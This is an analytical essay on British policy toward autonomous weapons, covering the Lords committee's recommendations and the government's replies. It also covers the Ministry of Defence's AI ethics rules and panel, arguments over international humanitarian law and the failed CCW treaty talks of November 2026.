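In Recommendation 22, the committee asked the government to show Parliament that it could carry out effective weapons reviews of AI-enabled AWS. The committee was particularly concerned about weapons that keep learning after deployment, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a new review. Moyes had favoured a stricter rule, a ban on weapons that keep learning their target profiles after activation.

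The government replied that reviews were already iterative and that a new one "would be appropriate" if an update materially changed a weapon. It did not define a material change, although the committee had asked for thresholds for that purpose. A weapon that learns could also change without engineers installing an update. The ministry did acknowledge that "evolved behaviour" might be a problem for its existing process, and said it was working on this with experts and other countries.

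The committee accepted that testing an autonomous weapon system against every possible situation "may be impossible", and asked for standards covering data quality and the interaction between people and machines. The Ministry of Defence replied that it already had robust testing procedures and would update them as necessary. Drone Wars UK was encouraged that the ministry admitted that its reviews would have to change and that a weapon might need retesting in a new environment.

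In Recommendation 19, the committee called for Britain to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, a subject outside the campaign's proposed treaty. The committee warned that AI could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, that an enemy could hack a system or corrupt its training data, and that people might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact.

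The government pledged instead to keep "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, and said it was encouraging other nuclear states to do the same. The pledge applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it allows AI in, for example, early warning. It rules out a machine launching a nuclear weapon by itself, but most of the committee's worries were about the information and time available to the person deciding. A prime minister could act on a false warning without breaking the pledge.

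### How the campaigners responded

When the report came out, the UK Campaign repeated its main demand in Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons*, urging the government to heed calls to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons and to support a treaty. Burt welcomed the committee's insistence on human control and dismissed much of the government's public position as "little more than window-dressing". He also found it telling that the government had kept military uses of AI off the agenda of its AI Safety Summit the month before.

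Drone Wars UK was more guarded about the report as a whole. It praised the committee's scepticism about the claimed benefits of autonomous weapons, but thought that in many respects the report was a road map for introducing AI into weapons and winning public support for it. It also speculated that pressure from the committee had influenced Britain's vote in November 2023 for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. That vote came a month before the report, so any influence must have come from the hearings.

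Drone Wars UK judged the government's reply more harshly. It called the reply "a public relations document" because, in its view, ministers had supported the recommendations that suited their plans and rejected the substantial challenges. It complained that Britain talked mostly to allies who already agreed with it, and that the government had promised to hold users of unethical military AI to account while counting Israel as a partner. The Ministry of Defence had named Israel only in a list of the 16 members of the AI Partnership for Defense, but the criticism stands because the reply did not explain how Britain would hold a partner to account.

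The charge that ministers followed their existing course is largely accurate. Most of the specific promises in their reply, including the two most important to the campaign, concerned work already under way, and they ended by saying that "Proceed with caution" mirrored the ministry's own approach. They did agree to consider an independent body to help oversee military AI, including how the ministry buys it.

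### The rules on dependable AI

One of those promises was a set of internal rules for putting the ministry's ethical principles into practice. The government said it would publish them in early 2024 as a Joint Service Publication, a policy document that applies across the armed forces. Drone Wars UK and other groups had long asked for such guidance. By May 2024 the Ministry of Defence had issued the rules internally, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The ministry's public version, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is dated November 2024, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government.

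The ministry kept its promise, but late. Part 1 is a directive covering every defence project that includes AI. It requires each main branch of the ministry to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and it sets requirements for training, ethical risk assessment and testing. But its cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Teams that cannot meet a requirement should "understand the risk and plan a route to compliance". The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describes the new senior officers as "in the foothills of this journey".

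The most important passage for the campaign explains why the rules contain no list of unacceptable weapons. The Ministry of Defence holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, never on what it does. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that developers could make any given concept acceptable. The campaign's proposed ban on weapons that target people takes nearly the opposite approach, since it depends entirely on what the weapon does. The ministry's rules would not prohibit an autonomous sentry gun, but its developer would have to show that people could control it.

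Outsiders also cannot check much of the detail. According to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for teams developing military AI, the second part of the publication, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, was not available to the public.

### The ethics panel and its papers

The government had claimed that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee wrote that "we have not found this yet to be the case". It asked the Ministry of Defence to publish the terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes of the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, of which Moyes was a member, along with an annual transparency report.

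The ministry was already moving in this direction before the committee reported. The panel's independent members had repeatedly called for openness. In *Military AI* (2023), published that August, the NGO Drone Wars UK released panel documents it had obtained through a freedom of information request and complained that the ministry refused to publish such papers itself. By the panel's meeting on 15 September, the ministry wanted to publish the minutes and was considering an annual report, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). The chair noted at that meeting that interest in the panel was growing and that the ministry and some members had given evidence to the Lords. The inquiry therefore probably added to existing pressure for openness.

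In its reply, the government promised to publish the AI Ethics Advisory Panel's membership, its terms of reference and the minutes of its first six meetings. The Ministry of Defence has since put all three on a public web page. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025) record the chair saying that publication would continue "as a matter of routine". On annual reporting, the government's reply had said only that it was examining options. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the department's work on responsible AI from the viewpoint of its senior officers, but it is not an account of the panel's advice.

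The committee also asked the ministry to expand the panel's remit "immediately" to cover the ethics of AI in autonomous weapons. The government replied that the terms of reference already covered this. Yet the ministry had earlier said that the panel took no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons, so those terms had not been enough to bring the subject before the panel.

The panel later discussed a closely related subject, AI systems that help people choose targets, at its eleventh meeting in December 2025. One point raised was that such systems could gradually make human judgement less central. But the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) also show that the panel had not met since February and that the ministry had yet to confirm its future chair. Members asked to meet more often. They also considered it a missed opportunity that the government's 2025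 Strategic Defence Review had said too little about Britain's responsibility for shaping the law and norms on military AI.

The government conceded less on other requests for openness. The committee asked for annual figures for defence spending on AI. The government replied that AI was usually one component of a larger system, and compared the task to pricing the AI inside a smartphone. It promised only to explore ways of giving a better picture. The NGO Drone Wars UK published its own list of 26 military AI programmes in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026), and said that the ministry had refused to give details of three, all belonging to the Royal Air Force. That October, Overton's *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, still criticised secrecy and weak safeguards.

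The ethics panel may no longer exist. Drone Wars UK reported in autumn 2026 that the ministry had replaced it with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", and remarked that experts were apparently "being preferred to ethics". In August 2026, the ministry's web page still described the panel as a current body.

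## Whether existing law is enough, and who should make new law

The Conservative government refused a treaty mainly because it believed that IHL already covered autonomous weapons and that new rules would constrain Britain while its enemies ignored them. It also wanted discussions to stay in the CCW, where any state can block a decision. Labour inherited all three positions when it took office in July 2024.

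### What humanitarian law already forbids

Autonomy is easiest to justify in a ship's missile defence. In a UK Parliament transcript of one of the Lords hearings, a questioner suggested that a ship defending itself in an obvious battle could have "almost full autonomy". The campaign worries more about weapons such as a drone that searches a city for people who match a sensor profile. The table shows each weapon in an easier and a harder setting.

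| Use of the weapon | Existing IHL | What the campaign's treaty would add | What depends on interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship under missile attack on the open sea switches on its defences | Allows it | Written limits on time and area, which the crew already observes | Very little |
| The crew leaves the same system on near a civilian air route | Forbids it if the expected civilian harm is excessive or the crew skips feasible precautions | The same written limits, which would now restrict the crew | Which precautions are feasible in a war zone |
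| A drone searches a crowded district for anyone who seems to carry a rifle | Forbids it | An explicit ban | Whether a better profile could ever make it lawful |
| A drone spends ten minutes attacking fighters in a block that civilians have left | May allow it | A ban, because the drone targets people | How sure the commander must be about who is still there |

The government is right about the crowded district. A person with a rifle may be a police officer or a shopkeeper, and a commander who used a weapon that could not tell them from combatants would break existing law. British ministers once claimed that existing law did more than this. In 2013, according to Article 36, the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt told MPs that it would prevent the development of weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

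Taken literally, Burt's statement would have outlawed the missile defences on the navy's ships. By 2022 the Ministry of Defence accepted weapons that select and attack targets, provided they had context-appropriate human involvement. A crew can provide that involvement in advance. The relevant rules of international humanitarian law had not changed between Burt's statement and 2022, but the government read them differently.

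That change helps the campaign's case, which is about interpretation. The campaign reported on a parliamentary roundtable in February 2025 where Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, spoke. Drew saw no gap in the law itself but a significant gap in how states interpret it, which had led to permissive uses of autonomous weapons. For example, IHL requires feasible precautions but does not set a maximum search time. One army could let the drone search for ten minutes and another for ten hours, and both could claim to have followed the rule.

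In Britain, serving military lawyers make this judgement when they review a new weapon. Their assessment then informs the instructions for using it, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*. British forces may therefore already have strict limits on how long and over what area some weapons can operate, but those limits would not bind anyone else.

Earl Attlee described a harder case in the Lords debate of 19 April 2024 (Hansard, 2024). A drone finds an enemy armoured unit parked in a tight square in the open, without camouflage, its soldiers sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. A competent officer who had read the intelligence summary would realise that the unit had given up, but a drone might not. IHL protects soldiers who have surrendered, so the law is clear enough once someone recognises the situation. The campaign's ban on targeting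 people would not help, because the drone targets vehicles. Minor's proposed duty to keep the attack close in time to the user's legal judgement might help, if the officer's information was recent.

IHL also applies only in armed conflict. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Enemark told the committee that the discussion need not be limited to armed conflict, because people also use weapons outside war. If a police force bought the drone listed in the table, human rights law would govern its use, and the government's argument about IHL would not apply.

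Most of this dispute would end if ministers answered Minor's list of duties one by one. If they believe IHL already requires users to limit a weapon's area and duration, Britain would give up no legal freedom by writing those limits into a treaty. If they do not, then on their reading IHL does not forbid everything the campaign fears. The evacuated block is different because the law may permit the attack and the campaign wants to ban it anyway. Whether to ban it is a moral choice, which interpreting existing law cannot settle.

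### Whether a treaty would restrain only those who obey it

Replying for the government in the April 2024 debate, the Earl of Minto, a Conservative defence minister, said that a new international instrument "would be a gift to our adversaries". He argued that states that wilfully ignore the law could use a definition of autonomous weapons to restrict the capabilities and legitimate research of states that respect it. The Earl of Erroll, a crossbencher, made a similar complaint about IHL in general, which he thought many countries used to "shackle" those that tend to obey it. His example was the treaty banning cluster munitions, which Britain had joined and one of its allies had not. He still supported that ban because he considered the weapon appalling.

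Attlee's version is harder to answer because it does not depend on anyone's bad faith. Both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their operators. Attlee said that, without a treaty, a country fighting for survival that had a drone able to find and attack targets after losing its link would have to use it or risk losing the war. He thought a suitable treaty would be hard to negotiate even if states gave it a very high priority. Lord Clement-Jones remarked that Attlee had in a sense argued against himself, having just explained what such a drone might get wrong.

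The campaign's treaty would allow Attlee's country only part of what it needs. A jammed drone could still attack tanks within a limited area and time, but it would not be allowed to target infantry. Campaigners should admit that this would be a real sacrifice in a war of survival.

In the debate, Lord Houghton, speaking for himself rather than the committee, complained of negativity among many of the expert witnesses. He said some were "technical doom-mongers", while others seemed to earn their living by turning "a practical problem of battlefield management" into an enormously complicated ethical one. He did not name anyone. He had declared advisory roles with three companies interested in military AI, so his remark about how people earn their living could apply to either side, and his criticisms do not answer Nolan's argument about proportionality. His stronger point was that the technical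 witnesses had disagreed so widely about risks and timescales that members kept feeling that they were missing some crucial fact.

Lord Houghton thought regulation would constrain Britain in ways that would not trouble many of its potential enemies, and he urged the minister not to let undue caution hold back progress. Yet he also considered the need to keep humans in charge perhaps the committee's most important finding. Lord Hamilton said he was less supportive of the report's position on international law than he perhaps should be, having signed the report, and was "absolutely certain" that nothing would happen in international law. He had not understood why the committee heard from so many people from Stop Killer Robots.

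Labour's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 repeated the worry about adversaries, describing Britain's competitors as "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards" in developing and using these technologies. On 30 June 2025 a Labour MP quoted the line in the Commons and asked the armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, what the government was doing to prevent harm from autonomous weapons in Britain and abroad. The exchange was a single oral question with one follow-up, though UNA-UK lists it as a debate. According to Hansard, Pollard answered that Britain would obey IHL and was taking part in international dialogue through the UN and elsewhere, but he did not mention a treaty.

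If the review is right about competitors, the voluntary standards that the government prefers have the same weakness as a treaty. In the April 2024 debate, Lord Stevens, a crossbencher, recommended the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, a set of non-binding principles. More than 50 countries had endorsed it, but Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had not. Minto also promised that Britain would identify dangerous uses of military AI and hold those responsible to account, which would be easier if there were agreed rules against such uses.

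The campaigners reply that treaties influence states that never join them. Coyle had told the Lords that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions stigmatised those weapons, and Andy Bailey of the UK Campaign cited both bans as models at a Westminster roundtable in 2025. At the February 2025 event, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt warned that autonomous weapons may soon reach armed groups, including terrorists, and said a treaty would help prevent their spread. This argument depends less on Russia's cooperation, because rules among the countries that make the components could still reduce supply. Some Conservatives share the concern about the weapons spreading. The UK Defence Journal reported that in June 2026 Baroness Helic told the Lords that autonomous weapons were cheap, scalable and hard to contain, and pressed the government on international controls.

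Recent history favours the campaign less than it did in 2023. Britain told the UN General Assembly in October 2025 that Russia had stayed out of most humanitarian disarmament treaties (United Kingdom, 2025). That same year, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. Stigma evidently does not always restrain a country that expects an invasion. But those states had kept to the ban for years, and the campaign never claimed that a treaty would always hold.

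Nobody can know how Russia would respond to the stigma of a treaty that does not exist, but it is easier to establish what Britain would lose under one. In the April 2024 debate Lord Clement-Jones asked how new law would threaten British defence interests, and Minto, short of time, promised to write to him about his questions. Minto also repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. If so, ministers should be able to name the weapon or research they fear losing, which would support their case better than the word "gift".

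### Consensus in Geneva or a majority in New York

The General Assembly first voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons in autumn 2023. UNA-UK's *Open Letter*, co-signed by British human rights organisations, urged the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, to support the resolution, and Britain did. The resolution, adopted on 22 December 2023, affirmed that international law applies to these weapons and began consultations on them. It did not open treaty negotiations, so Britain could vote for it without changing policy.

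Similar resolutions followed over the next two years. Salisbury CND's *UNGA passes resolution on use of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), relaying news from the global campaign, reports that the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted the third resolution on 6 November 2025 with the support of 156 states.

A majority in the Assembly could start treaty negotiations despite Russian objections, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The CCW works by consensus, so Russia can block negotiations there, but any treaty that emerged would have the agreement of all participating states. In November 2025 an MP asked whether the government supported negotiating a treaty in 2027. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025) records the reply of the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty, who said the CCW was the appropriate forum because it was "inclusive,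 expert and consensus based", so its conclusions would have the most meaningful impact. He did not say whether Britain wanted a treaty.

### Labour's change of tone

Labour had not promised a treaty while in opposition. Baroness Anderson, who had briefly sat on the committee, replied for the party in April 2024. She wanted Britain to agree a broad definition of autonomous weapons with its allies, or at least a common framework, and asked how the ministry would keep humans accountable if some weapons became fully autonomous.

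In September 2024 the new Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, told the General Assembly that armed forces were deploying AI "without agreed rules" and that Britain would lead again, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The UK Campaign saw early signs of a shift. But asked the following month whether ministers supported a treaty, a defence minister said only that Britain was working "constructively and proactively" on the GGE's existing mandate.

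In May 2025 Britain helped lead a joint statement at UN talks in New York that called the CCW the world's "best opportunity" to make progress. Article 36 believed the statement's real purpose was to stop states from discussing the subject anywhere but Geneva. The statement would have been more convincing if Britain had then pushed for negotiations there.

### The draft rules

By 2025 the GGE, under Dutch chairmanship, had spent more than a year revising a "rolling text", a draft of what an agreement might contain. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is close to the definition the Lords had proposed two years earlier. None of the wording counted as agreed until states had agreed on all of it.

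States argued at length over two points in 2025, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute that studies armed conflict. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description. States also debated the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which combines the UK's term "context-appropriate" with the campaign's term "control".

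The draft did not contain the ban on weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to add the ban and references to human rights law, but thought both could wait for the negotiations. Article 36 considered the ban critical but did not expect to get it soon. Both organisations still wanted states to go ahead, so by then campaigners were willing to start from a text without one of the treaty's two main prohibitions.

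In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. France, Germany and 12 other NATO members joined the statement, but Britain did not. Britain otherwise took an active part in the talks. In a working paper, the United Kingdom (2025) credited the rolling text with much of the group's progress, and British diplomats spoke at least five times at the March 2026 session. By September 2026, 76 states backed negotiations based on the text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the membership.

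### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members had to decide what to do next at their Review Conference in Geneva, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the global campaign counted 130 states worldwide in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Partway through the week, a Stop Killer Robots headline put the number in favour at the conference itself at 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

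Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced how the proposal's wording weakened over the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, all the important parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Overnight on Friday, its supporters gave up the commitment to a protocol and offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that they would have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional.

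Accounts differ on how far the United States was to blame. Løvold blamed it, along with Russia, for gradually weakening the text. But diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had sought consensus while Russia filibustered, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the newspaper's report.

Britain did not cause the failure in Geneva, but it did not side with the majority. The same summary places it among the countries that resisted a binding law and argued for a non-binding agreement. France and Germany were in that group too, although both had signed the 2025 call for negotiations. The two positions are consistent, because the call was for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be a treaty. Still, their resistance to a binding law makes Article 36's contrast between a silent Britain and a willing France and Germany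 look weaker than it did in 2025.

Labour therefore changed the tone of British policy but not its substance. Starmer acknowledged a lack of agreed rules, which Minto had not done, and neither Pollard nor Doughty repeated the claim in their answers that a treaty would help Britain's adversaries. But in November 2026 Labour's position was still roughly the one it had inherited on the two points that mattered most to the campaign, a binding treaty and willingness to negotiate outside the CCW.

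The conference also weakened the government's case for the CCW. Consensus is worth waiting for if it eventually brings the major military powers under a common rule, but after 13 years of talks Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate". The Guardian noted that the CCW had not produced a new law on weapons in 30 years. NPR reported that negotiators still insisted the deal was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could function. Løvold concluded that states serious about new rules would have to pursue them elsewhere.

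If Russia and the United States accept binding limits in the CCW by the two-year deadline in 2028, the government will have been right to wait for them. If they do not, a General Assembly majority would have to negotiate a treaty without them to find out whether it is worth having. Stop Killer Robots had already said that getting a binding instrument mattered more than where states negotiated it.
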